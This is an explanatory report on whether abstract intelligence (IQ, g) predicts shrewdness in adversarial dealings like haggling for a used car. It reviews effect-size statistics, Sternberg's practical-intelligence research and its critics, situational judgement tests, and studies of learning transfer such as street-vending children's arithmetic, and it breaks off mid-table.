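# Book smarts and street smarts: does abstract intelligence carry over to social judgement when others are out to win?

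## What the two words mean and how the link is measured

In everyday speech, "book smarts" means skill at abstract problems like those in schoolbooks and tests, and "street smarts" means skill at handling people, especially people who want something from you. A common belief is that people who are strong in one are weak in the other, so that a gifted mathematician is likely to overpay at the market. Psychologists have studied parts of this belief for about a century, and economists have added laboratory games and bargaining experiments. The evidence is scattered, partly because handling an opponent, as when buying a used car, takes several skills at once.

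A woman wants a seven-year-old hatchback that a private seller has advertised at £6,500. She has decided beforehand to pay no more than £5,800. The seller would take £5,200, but he tells her that another buyer is coming at four o'clock, that he turned down £6,300 last week and that the gearbox has never given trouble. He adds that she obviously knows her cars. Some of this is true. To come away with a good deal she has to do six things:

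1. Value the car, from its age, mileage and condition and the prices of similar cars.
2. Read the seller: tell from his face, voice and manner whether he is anxious, irritated or at ease.
3. Predict his next move, for instance what he will do if she offers £5,000 or starts to leave.
4. Trade concessions: choose an opening offer, decide how fast to give ground, and ask for something in return, such as new tyres.
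5. Spot lies, about the other buyer and about the gearbox.
6. Hold to her limit of £5,800 after an hour of flattery and hurry.

Only the valuation part of the purchase looks much like a test question. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) distinguish well-defined problems, such as a puzzle with fixed rules and a stated goal, from ill-structured ones, in which the solver has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The purchase as a whole is ill-structured, and unlike most such problems, it involves an opponent, the seller, who profits from the buyer's mistakes and is trying to cause them.

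### General mental ability, IQ and street smarts

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one involves defining words and another involves finding the next shape in a series. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts this among the best-established findings in psychology. General mental ability, or g, is what the scores have in common. Researchers extract it by factor analysis, a statistical method for describing many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, where variance is a measure of how much people's scores differ.

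IQ is the usual estimate of g. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) defines IQ as a person's average performance across cognitive tests relative to people of the same age in the same country. Most tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so about 2.3% of people score 130 or higher.

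*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group takes two different and varied sets of tests, the g from one set correlates highly with the g from the other, so g depends little on which tests are used. Nobody has settled why scores on different tests correlate. The more common view is that g is a real property of the mind that raises performance on every test. The alternative is that g only summarises performance and is a by-product of whatever the tests share. The answer matters for the car example. If g is a single mental resource, it should help with any of the six tasks that takes thought, but if it summarises overlapping skills, those skills should help only with tasks that use them.

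In *g Theory*, Gottfredson takes the first view. She describes g as a broad capacity for making sense of one's surroundings and working out what to do, "not merely book learning". She also calls it strictly cognitive rather than social or emotional, and holds that it gives the largest advantage in tasks that people do alone, that involve complex information and that aim at getting something done correctly. If she is right, higher g should help a good deal with valuing the car and rather less with reading the seller.

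She also notes that IQ tests measure the best a person can do in favourable conditions, and that distraction, fatigue and anxiety make people perform below that level. This matters for the last of the six tasks, because a seller who invents a rival buyer is deliberately making the conditions unfavourable.

"Street smarts" has no agreed measure comparable to IQ. *Practical Intelligence* (2019), a handbook chapter, treats it as another name for practical intelligence, which Robert Sternberg holds to be largely distinct from general intelligence (g), and discusses that idea in occupations including sales, primary teaching and policing. This report uses the term more narrowly to mean judging and acting well in adversarial situations, where another party gains by misleading or outmanoeuvring you. This definition excludes knowing how to get a form through a town hall and being good company.

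### Three separate questions

Arguments about book smarts and street smarts tend to run three questions together.

- Are street smarts a distinct ability, or g applied to people?
- Do people with higher IQs tend to have more of them?
- Does training in abstract thinking improve them?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. For example, the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of data sets from mental tests and identified eight broad abilities below g, including visual processing, memory and speed. Gottfredson reports that these abilities can be told apart, and that some of them, especially spatial perception, improve predictions of performance in fields such as the visual arts. Yet all of them correlate highly with g. An ability can therefore be distinct and still be more common among people with high IQs, so proving that street smarts are a separate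 ability would not show that clever people lack them.

Whether training improves bargaining is a separate question from whether people with high IQs bargain better. If they do, the reason could be a lasting difference between people that no course alters, and a year of logic puzzles would not help the car buyer. Gottfredson sees no compelling evidence that any kind of education or brain training has raised g itself, and holds that the apparent gains either fade or fail to generalise. If IQ and bargaining are unrelated, a short course in estimating probabilities might still help everyone who took it by the same amount, which would leave the correlation at zero.

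The three questions also call for different evidence. To show that street smarts are distinct, a researcher needs a test of them that predicts real outcomes better than IQ does alone. To find out whether they correlate with IQ, the researcher must measure both in the same people. Testing the effect of training requires an experiment on transfer, which means using something learned in one setting in another, preferably with people randomly assigned to the training.

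### What a correlation of 0.2 looks like

Most of the evidence on whether higher-IQ people are more street-smart consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures go together across people. At 0, a person's standing on one measure doesn't help predict their standing on the other, while at 1 it predicts it exactly.

Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is 4% at r = 0.2. The other 96% reflects everything else that makes people's scores differ, including measurement error.

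The correlation r is easier to picture as the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher IQ also does better on the other measure. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, showed that for measures that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

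Geometrically, the formula treats the two measures as directions on a sheet of paper, with an angle between them whose cosine is r. The angle is 90 degrees if the measures are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The chance that they rank a random pair of people in opposite orders is the angle divided by 180. At r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the rankings conflict a third of the time and agree the rest. At r = 0.2 the angle is about 78 degrees, and they agree 56% of the time.

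| Correlation (r) | Variance in common | Chance that the higher-IQ member of a random pair also does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |

*CL*, a teaching note on the measure (Wuensch, 2015), repeats Dunlap's example of the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated at 0.40 in data that Karl Pearson published in 1896. At that correlation, if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. Most people would say that height runs in families, but would not be surprised by a tall man with a short son.

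Ozer and Funder (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, regard a correlation of 0.30 as large for psychology. They suspect that one of 0.40 or more is a gross overestimate that will seldom hold up in large samples or repeat studies. A correlation of 0.2 between IQ and some street-smart skill would therefore be a real tendency of ordinary size, though IQ would still be a poor guide to any one person's skill.

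### When the sample shrinks the link

A correlation depends on who is in the sample, and many samples in this field consist of university students, who differ in IQ less than the public does. When people differ little on one measure, its correlation (r) with other measures falls, an effect called range restriction. For example, height matters in basketball, but it would be a weaker guide to who plays best among professionals, who are all very tall.

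The standard correction, which Revelle, in *rangeCorrection*, gives as Thorndike's Case 2, is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the sample, r′ the estimate for the population, and u the population's standard deviation divided by the sample's. Suppose a study of students finds r = 0.20 between IQ and bargaining results, and that the students' IQs have a standard deviation of 10 against 15 in the population. Then u is 1.5. The top of the fraction is 0.30, the bottom is the square root of 1.05, and r′ comes to about 0.29. For the random pair, that moves the chance from 56% to a little over 59%.

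The formula is easy to calculate, but it is harder to know when to apply it. It assumes that someone chose the sample on the measure in question. Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that this is rare, since selection is usually based on something else, such as school grades, that is related to both measures. Using the formula also requires a sound figure for the spread in both groups, and according to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, few of the original studies report one.

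Research on hiring shows how far this correction can go wrong. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies statistically, put the correlation between mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that this figure is much too high. Analysts had estimated range restriction from studies that tested applicants before hiring, where the restriction can be severe, and then applied the same correction to every study in the pool. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had chosen largely on other grounds and whose scores were usually not much restricted.

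Without the blanket correction the estimate dropped to 0.31, and newer data lowered it to 0.23. If two workers are picked at random, the one with more mental ability does the better job 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.51, and 57% of the time at 0.23. Sackett and colleagues object to how the formula was used, not to the formula itself. Other specialists dispute their figures and consider leaving out a correction a subjective decision that itself lowers the estimate. It is therefore useful to compare a corrected correlation with the uncorrected one.

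An average can also hide wide variation. Sackett and colleagues put the standard deviation between settings at 0.14 around the mean of 0.31, so the link could be 0.13 in one workplace and nearly 0.5 in another. The same caution applies to any pooled figure for street smarts, because a laboratory game and a car sale may have little in common.

### Why the brilliant but naive come to mind

Nearly everyone can name a counterexample, somebody brilliant who is hopeless at dealing with people. These examples are usually genuine, but they cannot show that brilliance and poor social skills tend to go together.

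Suppose that IQ and street smarts correlate at 0.2 in a city of 100,000 adults, so that clever people are on average somewhat shrewder than others. About 2,300 of the adults will have an IQ of 130 or more. If both measures follow the normal distribution, some 700 of those will still fall below the city's average in street smarts. That is enough people to produce many true stories, such as those about professors who bought a bad car. People don't tell stories about the other 1,600, who are at or above average, or about the many people of ordinary intelligence who bought an equally bad car. Judging the link would require counting all of these groups, but people mainly remember the clever people who lack street smarts, because they make good anecdotes.

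Selection can shrink a correlation, but it can also create one where almost none existed. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test for the effect*, show this with simulated data on university admissions. They generated 1,000 applicants with two nearly unrelated scores (r = 0.01) and admitted the 20% with the highest sum. Among those admitted, the correlation was -0.71, because an applicant who was weak on one score could get in only by being strong on the other.

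The same effect as in the admissions example can arise with intelligence and social skill in a law firm or a university department. If people can get in on the strength of either, those inside will correctly notice that their cleverest colleagues tend to be less socially skilled, but they will be wrong to think this is true of people in general. The cleverest members may be no worse with people than the average person, and only seem so beside colleagues who were hired for their social skill.

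The belief is widespread. In *The Mad Genius Stereotype*, Baudson (2016) surveyed a representative sample of 1,029 German adults, with funding from Mensa in Germany, a society for people with high IQs. Respondents fell into two groups that both credited gifted people with high potential and achievement, but about two thirds of the sample also expected them to have emotional problems and be socially difficult. Respondents who knew a gifted person were no less likely to hold this view. According to Baudson's review, most studies of gifted people find that their social abilities are much like everyone else's.

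Unrepresentative samples can mislead research just as they mislead personal experience. One much-cited study reported high rates of psychological disorder among 3,715 members of American Mensa. Williams and colleagues object that these people had taken an IQ test and then chosen to join a society, and that children often take such tests because a parent or teacher has noticed a behavioural problem. They instead used the UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers who were between 40 and 69 when they joined, and compared 16,137 people at least two standard deviations above the population mean in g with 236,273 in the broad middle. The high scorers had no more mental disorders, and their odds of feeling socially isolated were 15% lower. This counts against the stereotype of the lonely genius, but it is only indirect evidence about the car buyer, since a person can have plenty of friends and still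 be fooled by a seller who claims another buyer is coming at four.

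## Practical intelligence as a separate ability

In 1976 the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser contrasted the problems people meet in school with those they meet in life, and Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner built a theory of intelligence on the contrast. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) lists the differences. An academic problem is well defined and set by somebody else. It comes with all the information needed, has one right answer and one way of reaching it, and has little to do with ordinary experience. A practical problem often has to be noticed and put into words first. Information is missing, several solutions are defensible but all have drawbacks, and the person solving it cares how it turns out. The car purchase is a practical problem, since both paying £5,400 and walking away could be sensible.

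Given these differences, Hedlund and colleagues are not surprised that people who are good at one kind of problem may not be good at the other. Studies of racetrack gamblers and street traders support this view. But tasks that look very different can still draw on the same ability. The sprint and the long jump have different rules, yet many of the same people do well in both. Researchers therefore have to test whether practical problems require a separate ability.

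### Sternberg's theory

Sternberg (2005), in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. He holds that people use the same mental processes, such as defining a problem and checking a solution, for all three, but apply them to different kinds of task. Practical intelligence means applying them to one's experience in order to adapt to an environment, change it or leave it for another. A worker with a difficult manager, for example, can adjust to her habits, persuade her to change them or find another job.

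Most of the research concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from experience and seldom put into words. Hedlund and colleagues give the example of an army company commander whose superior interfered in everything. The commander found that he kept most of his freedom by solving problems himself and going to his superior only with the two he couldn't handle. A fellow commander who constantly brought the superior routine matters lost his command after a year. The lesson is a rule for action that no manual contains: someone with a micromanaging superior should bring him only the problems they can't solve.

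Sternberg and his colleagues regard the ability to acquire and use such rules as part of practical intelligence. Their tests measure knowledge rather than this ability, and much of the later dispute is about whether one can infer the ability from the knowledge.

### How a tacit-knowledge test works

A tacit-knowledge test is a kind of situational judgement test, in which people read about a work or social problem and judge which response is best. In one example from Hedlund and colleagues, a manager has to deal with a dispute between two subordinates. The manager could meet each of them separately to hear their side, or bring them together to air their grievances. The test-taker rates how good each response is.

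There is no logical proof that one response is better, so the test's designers usually give the same questions to experts, people who have done well in the occupation, and use their average ratings as the key. A candidate's score is commonly the sum of the squared differences between the candidate's ratings and the experts' averages, so a lower score is better. The table applies this method to the dispute, with invented ratings from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

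| Response | Experts' average | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet each subordinate separately | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Bring both together | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Total of squared gaps | | 1 | 18 | 5 |

Ann largely agrees with the experts, and Ben has their preferences backwards. Carl gave everything a 4, perhaps because he had no idea, and still scored far better than Ben. Under this method, then, someone with no know-how can improve their score by avoiding extreme ratings. Candidates also score better when they agree with successful people. Such agreement is usually a good sign, but a candidate who saw something the experts had missed would score worse for it.

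Nobody in the dispute question is trying to fool the candidate. Sternberg describes a test for salespeople that comes closer to an adversarial situation. The candidate tries to sell advertising space over the telephone to the examiner, who plays a customer and raises objections. But the examiner gains nothing by winning, and most of the evidence comes from written questions.

### What the studies found

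Wagner and Sternberg's first studies, published in 1985, tested business managers and academic psychologists. Among the psychologists, higher scores went with more publications, more citations and a post in a better department. Among 29 bank managers, scores correlated at 0.48 with merit pay rises. That is a high correlation for psychology, but the sample was so small that true values from about 0.14 to 0.72 (the 95% confidence interval) are reasonably compatible with the result.

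In Wagner and Sternberg's 1990 study of business executives, tacit-knowledge scores accounted for 32% of the variance in performance on a management simulation beyond what an IQ test accounted for. But only 45 executives took part, and their IQs probably varied less than the public's, which would make IQ look like a weaker predictor than it is.

The military studies used larger samples. Sternberg reports that in a study with 562 participants, a test of tacit knowledge for military leadership predicted ratings of leaders' effectiveness. According to Hedlund and colleagues, the test explained 4 to 6% of the variance beyond what a verbal intelligence test explained. A test that explained 4 to 6% by itself would have a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24, which is much lower than in the study of executives but still useful to an army choosing officers.

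In Kenya, Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 village children on something schools don't teach, the use of herbal medicines, which the children took or gave to others about once a week. Knowledge of the medicines didn't correlate with scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with vocabulary. Sternberg's preferred explanation is that many families expect their children to farm and teach them accordingly, so children who learn the herbs well put less effort into school, and those who put more effort into school learn less about the herbs. This is plausible, but it explains the result by how children spend their time. Vocabulary also has to be learned, and time spent learning one subject isn't available for the other.

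In *Academic and Practical Intelligence*, Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2004) tested whether the two kinds of intelligence are largely distinct among the Yup'ik, an indigenous people of south-west Alaska. They gave 261 young people conventional tests and a test of local know-how, including hunting, fishing and weather. Rural children tended to do better on the local test, and those from a more urban community did better on vocabulary. For the rural children, the local test also better predicted how adults and peers rated their practical skills. They recommend tests of "everyday domain-specified knowledge" as a supplement to academic ones. This modest conclusion is well supported, since vocabulary tests are a poor measure of skills such as reading sea ice, but it doesn't require a second general intelligence.

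### Gottfredson's critique and Sternberg's reply

In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, Gottfredson (2003) criticized the stronger version of the theory. Sternberg and seven colleagues had claimed in a 2000 book that there is a general factor of practical intelligence, distinct from g, that predicts later success at least as well as g does. Most of Gottfredson's objections can be checked against what Sternberg and his colleagues have published.

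She accused them of reporting results selectively. Their descriptions of the link with IQ give this some support. Sternberg wrote in 2005 that tacit-knowledge scores do not correlate with conventional intelligence tests. But in his 2002 review with Hedlund, he had reported correlations with verbal reasoning ranging from near zero to 0.25 among military leaders, and said that other researchers had found a correlation of 0.25 between a practical intelligence test and g among undergraduates. Koke and Vernon (2003), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement*, noticed a similar discrepancy about another of Sternberg's tests. The 2000 book described that test as unrelated to general intelligence, although Sternberg's own 1996 data had shown significant correlations.

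Another objection was that the evidence came from a small number of poorly documented studies in five occupations. Sternberg says his group has measured tacit knowledge in over two dozen occupations, but writing a test for an occupation is much easier than showing that it predicts success better than IQ does. The samples were also often small and select. With 45 people, a true correlation of zero can easily produce sample values anywhere between about -0.29 and 0.29, so a nonsignificant result can't rule out a modest link with g. Range restriction also makes such links look weaker. If the officers' scores had only two thirds of the population's spread, the standard correction would raise their correlation of 0.25 to about 0.36.

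Range restriction cannot explain all of the low correlations, though. Correcting for it leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, and several studies found correlations close to zero, including one of Air Force recruits who took a test written for managers. Recruits have little reason to know how managers solve problems, so their answers may have been mostly guesses, which would not correlate with other test scores.

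Gottfredson's most important objection is that tacit knowledge is simply job knowledge. On this view, a high score shows that a person has learned how an occupation works, which is valuable but no reason to propose a new intelligence. One of Sternberg's own findings supports her. In the study of 562 military participants, the tacit knowledge test for military leaders predicted leadership ratings, but the one for managers did not. Hedlund and Horvath, in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, likewise found that the military test did better than the managers' test. Leading soldiers and managing staff have much in common, so if a general practical ability produced high scores on both tests, the managers' test should have predicted the officers' ratings to some extent. The result is what one would expect if each test measures knowledge of a particular line of work.

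Sternberg (2003) responded in the same issue of the journal *Intelligence* with *Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence*, which defended his work on practical intelligence as part of a larger body of research on all three abilities. Gottfredson then replied with *On Sternberg's "Reply to Gottfredson"*. The exchange settled little, since in 2005 Sternberg was still claiming that tests of tacit knowledge may have a general factor of their own, and Gottfredson has continued to treat g as the one highly general mental ability.

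Sternberg's strongest evidence is that tests of tacit knowledge for different occupations correlate at about 0.5. If the tests measured only job knowledge, it would be hard to explain why someone who knows how academics get ahead should also know how managers do. But the tests have other things in common. They reward people for avoiding extreme ratings, as Carl's score did, and they draw on general good sense about colleagues and bosses. Personality could also contribute, since a considerate person may favour the responses that experts prefer in any workplace. Researchers would have to measure all of these before they could attribute the correlation to practical intelligence.

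### Brody and the triarchic test

Sternberg also wrote a single test of all three abilities, the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test. It has three multiple-choice parts and an essay for each ability. In the practical multiple-choice parts, test-takers solve everyday problems in a teenager's life, do arithmetic for things like buying tickets to a ball game, and find a route on an amusement park map. In the analytical parts, they work out the meaning of an invented word, the next number in a series and the missing piece of a pattern.

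The ticket and map questions are academic problems by Neisser's criteria, because someone else has set them, they include all the information needed, and each has one right answer. It would be surprising if they didn't depend on g.

Nathan Brody, a psychologist at Wesleyan University, reanalysed Sternberg's data in *Construct validity of the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test* (2003). He compared the scores with a test of fluid reasoning, which is reasoning about unfamiliar material with little help from learned knowledge. After correction for unreliability, the correlations were 0.69 for the analytical score, 0.73 for the creative score and 0.44 for the practical score. A test is less reliable the more a person's score would vary with the occasion or the choice of questions, and this variation lowers the test's correlations with other measures. The correction divides the observed correlation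 by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For example, an observed correlation of 0.30 between tests with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 becomes 0.30 / √0.40, or about 0.47.

The first two of Brody's figures are a serious problem for the theory. The creative score, which is supposed to reflect a separate ability, correlated slightly more strongly with fluid reasoning than the analytical score did. The figure of 0.44 is more favourable to Sternberg, because the practical score shared about 19% of its variance with fluid reasoning, against 48% for the analytical score. Brody had already corrected for noise, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Something besides fluid reasoning probably influenced the practical scores.

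That something could be a practical ability, but it could equally be reading skill, familiarity with maps or several small, unrelated things. Showing that it was practical intelligence would require evidence that the leftover part of the score predicts how people manage in life. The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain, because the correction magnifies chance errors along with the correlation, especially for the least reliable score. The students were also taking part in research on gifted children, so range restriction probably lowered all three figures. Even if 0.44 is accurate, it is far from the independence claimed in stronger statements of the theory. If two students were picked at random, the one with the better fluid reasoning would have the higher practical score about 64% of the time.

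Sternberg argued that the scores overlap because multiple-choice questions share a format, and people who are good at that format will do well whatever the content. His analysis of 326 high-school students, which included the essays and adjusted for format, found analytical, creative and practical factors that did not correlate. In a follow-up paper, Brody (2003) replied that the multiple-choice parts have g in common, and that Sternberg had removed g and called it format. He noted that, after this removal, the multiple-choice scores for two of the three abilities had almost no relationship with the essay scores meant to measure the same abilities. If a practical ability existed apart from g and format, it should appear in both types of score.

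Later data from other researchers mostly support Brody. Chooi, Long and Thompson (2014), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g*, gave the test to 343 students at two American universities. Practical scores correlated at 0.64 with analytical scores and at 0.59 with scores on the ACT or SAT, the standard American admissions tests. Practical scores predicted college grades less well (0.19) than analytical scores did (0.32). Admission scores differed a good deal between the two universities, so pooling the students widened the range of scores and probably raised the correlations somewhat.

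The same paper compared statistical models of the answers, and the result was closer than its title suggests. A model with separate analytical, creative and practical factors fitted slightly better than a plain model with g alone. A modified g model fitted better than either, but it had five more adjustable parameters than the plain one, and modifying a model to suit the data generally improves its fit to those data. In an earlier study of 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain, Sternberg had found that the best model had three correlated factors. Most people who believe in g could accept that, since they already recognise distinguishable but correlated abilities below g.

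### What situational judgement tests measure

Employers also use questions about awkward moments at work, much like those used by Sternberg's group. They have given situational judgement tests for decades, which gives researchers much larger samples for studying what such questions measure. A 2001 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel and colleagues estimated the tests' average correlation with general mental ability at 0.46, although the figure varied widely from test to test. It estimated their correlation with job performance at 0.34.

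A larger meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues in 2007, *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*, lowered both estimates and traced some of the variation to the tests' instructions. Scores correlated at 0.35 with mental ability when people were asked which response was best, and at 0.19 when they were asked what they would probably do. Scores on the second kind of test were more closely related to personality, especially to how agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable people said they were. This makes sense, because a hot-tempered manager may know that he should hear both sides of a dispute and also know that he would shout.

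Both kinds of situational judgement test predicted job performance about equally well, with a correlation of 0.26. Adding a situational judgement test to a test of mental ability raised the correlation with performance by 0.03 to 0.05, but adding one to measures of both mental ability and personality raised it by only 0.01 to 0.02. Situational judgement tests therefore seem to measure a mixture of g, personality and learned knowledge of how workplaces run, and little else that helps predict performance. A separate practical ability might still exist, but these tests have not isolated one that adds much to the prediction.

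Experience may also explain scores on tacit-knowledge tests, but it is hard to measure. Hedlund and colleagues report that salespeople and managers with more years of experience usually scored higher. In two other studies, however, one of civilian managers and one of military leaders, people who had spent longer in a job or organisation scored lower, while those of higher rank scored higher. Hedlund and colleagues suggest that people who learn quickly get promoted and move on, so rank is the better sign of useful experience. This may be right, but rank also depends partly on g, so a correlation between rank and test scores could reflect either experience or g.

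### How well g predicts job performance

The claim that practical intelligence predicts success at least as well as g depends on how well g predicts it. When Sternberg and Gottfredson were arguing in 2003, the accepted correlation between g and job performance was still 0.51. Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022 and then to 0.23, so tacit knowledge now has a much lower correlation to match.

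In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected in 2023 that people already in a job can differ much less in mental ability than applicants do, even if the employer never gave them an ability test, because employers choose staff by methods related to ability. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran also objected that year to treating this restriction in range among existing staff as negligible. Sackett and colleagues replied that correcting for it requires a credible estimate of its size.

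Suppose an employer interviews applicants and hires the better-rated half. If interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with mental ability, the standard deviation of ability among those hired will be about 92% of what it was among the applicants, and correcting for that raises a correlation of 0.23 to roughly 0.25. If the ratings correlated at 0.8 with ability, the standard deviation would fall to 77% and the corrected figure would be about 0.29. The critics can fairly point out that schooling and career choice narrow the range further before anyone applies, but only severe restriction would bring the corrected figure back to 0.51.

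The lower estimate for mental ability makes Sternberg's claim about prediction easier to defend. In the 2022 revision, the correlation with job performance was 0.26 for situational judgement tests and 0.31 for mental ability, which is close enough for the ranking to depend on the job and the study. This does not support his claim that practical intelligence is a separate ability. Tests of job knowledge, which directly measure what people know about the work, predicted performance better than either, at 0.40, and nobody describes job knowledge as a kind of intelligence.

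### A separate ability or acquired knowledge

Sternberg's group has shown that know-how matters, that schools don't teach much of it and that an IQ test is a poor substitute for testing it directly. The group has not shown that a single practical ability produces this know-how. Such a general ability should make people good at practical problems in many fields, but the best test of this, the managers' questionnaire given to military leaders, produced evidence against it. Another of Sternberg's studies asked 40 people to judge from photographs which couples were real and which of two colleagues was the boss. Scores on the two tasks didn't correlate with IQ, but they didn't correlate with each other either.

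The alternative is that people acquire practical knowledge field by field, with g as one of several things that help. Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Alice Outerbridge supported this in 1986 with data on workers in four military jobs. More able workers did better mainly because they had learned more about the job, and time in the job also increased knowledge. This account explains why the correlation between practical knowledge and g varies so much. Among people with similar opportunities to learn, those with higher g should learn more. Where opportunities differ, as they did between Kenyan children headed for farming and those headed for further schooling, the correlation can vanish or reverse.

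I therefore expect the car buyer's chances to depend more on how many used cars she has bought than on any general practical ability.

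## Whether skill learned in one setting carries over to another

Since around 1900, psychologists have tested whether studying hard subjects strengthens the mind in general, and their results have mostly counted against the idea. Nineteenth-century educators had defended Latin and geometry on the ground that such subjects strengthen the mind much as exercise strengthens a muscle, a view known as formal discipline. On this view, a course in logic or years of playing chess could help someone who is buying a used car for the first time.

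### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, trained people on a narrow task and tested them on similar tasks before and after. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate with rectangles but improved less with other shapes, and some didn't improve with those at all. Their accuracy varied unevenly even within the range they had practised. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but only 3.1 for an area of 42, and such jumps were more common than expected by chance.

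Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another only where the two share identical elements, such as a fact, a habit or a method. One participant was an exception to the general result because they had learned to correct for a constant error, a habit as useful for triangles as for rectangles.

The theory is hard to refute, since after any successful transfer one can usually find an element the two tasks had in common. It also leaves room for quite general learning. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under water, where refraction makes things appear in the wrong place. Boys who had learned about refraction did no better than the others at first, but when the depth changed they carried the principle over and adjusted faster.

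Later research has found plenty of near transfer, between closely related tasks, but little far transfer, between loosely related ones. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability* cites several meta-analyses of music lessons and of training in working memory, the capacity to hold and use information in mind for a short time. It reports that the lessons and training had effects close to zero on cognitive ability and school results when the comparison group did another activity instead. Detterman (1993) went further and argued that people rarely transfer what they learn at all.

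### How far a logic course would have to reach

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, argued that researchers had disagreed for a century because they compared unlike cases. They proposed grading each case on nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner carries over: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether it should improve speed, accuracy or the choice of approach; and whether the learner has to remember it unprompted. The other six concern how the two settings differ. The table compares two people who come to look at the hatchback, one who has just taken a logic course and one who has bought a used motorbike.

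| Difference in | From a logic course | From buying a used motorbike |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Far: arguments, then vehicles and prices | Near: vehicles and prices both times |
| Physical context | Far: a classroom, then a seller's drive | Near: a seller's drive both times |
| Time | Days or years | Days or years |
| Function | Far: marks, then money | Near: money both times |
| Social context | Far: working alone, then facing an opponent | Near: an opponent both times |
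| Modality | Far: written symbols, then talk and inspection | Near: talk and inspection both times |

The logic course is also at a disadvantage on the other three dimensions. It teaches a general principle, the buyer has to choose her own approach, and nobody prompts her to use what she learned. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes three ways in which applying earlier learning can fail: students may never have learned the material properly, may not realise that it applies, or may realise that it does but still be unable to apply it. The car buyer can easily fail to realise that it applies. When a seller says that another buyer is coming at four, so she had better decide now, his argument has a doubtful premise and a weak conclusion, but it doesn't look like an argument from an exam, and he gains if she doesn't notice the flaws.

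Barnett and Ceci think there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions. They reject any single figure for the size of far transfer, and note that many critical conditions haven't been tested. The motorbike buyer should clearly have an advantage over the logician, but the scheme can't be used to estimate its size.

### Arithmetic in the market and in the classroom

Arithmetic is a good test of transfer because the same sum can come up in a shop and in a lesson. Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. An interviewer posing as a customer asked 63 questions about prices and change, and the children got 98.2% of them right. Within a week, the same interviewer gave them a formal test based on the same problems. They got 73.7% of the word problems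 right, but only 36.8% of the sums without context.

The children used different methods in the two settings. One 12-year-old had to find the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When selling, he reasoned that three cost 105 and added the fourth in two steps to reach 140. On paper, he multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote down 200. He knew the price of four coconuts but relied on a school procedure he had only half learned.

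Five children are too few to show how common this is. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 working children in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience. Researchers posing as customers went to about two thirds of the working children and bought unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out both prices (16 and 21 rupees), add them to get 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note.

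In Kolkata, 95 to 98% of the 201 children got such a transaction right by their second try, and most did the arithmetic in their heads. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard written test, although most had stayed in school long enough to have encountered division. When the researchers read similar division problems aloud, only 3% succeeded, so reading difficulty did not explain the failures.

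In Delhi, the researchers also tested whether skill carried over in the opposite direction, by having schoolchildren run a pretend shop with plastic goods and money. In the first round, the children could use pen and paper and take as long as they liked. In a later round, they had a time limit and no paper, which was closer to real market conditions.

| Task in Delhi | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
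|---|---|---|
| First round: three sales (real or pretend) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
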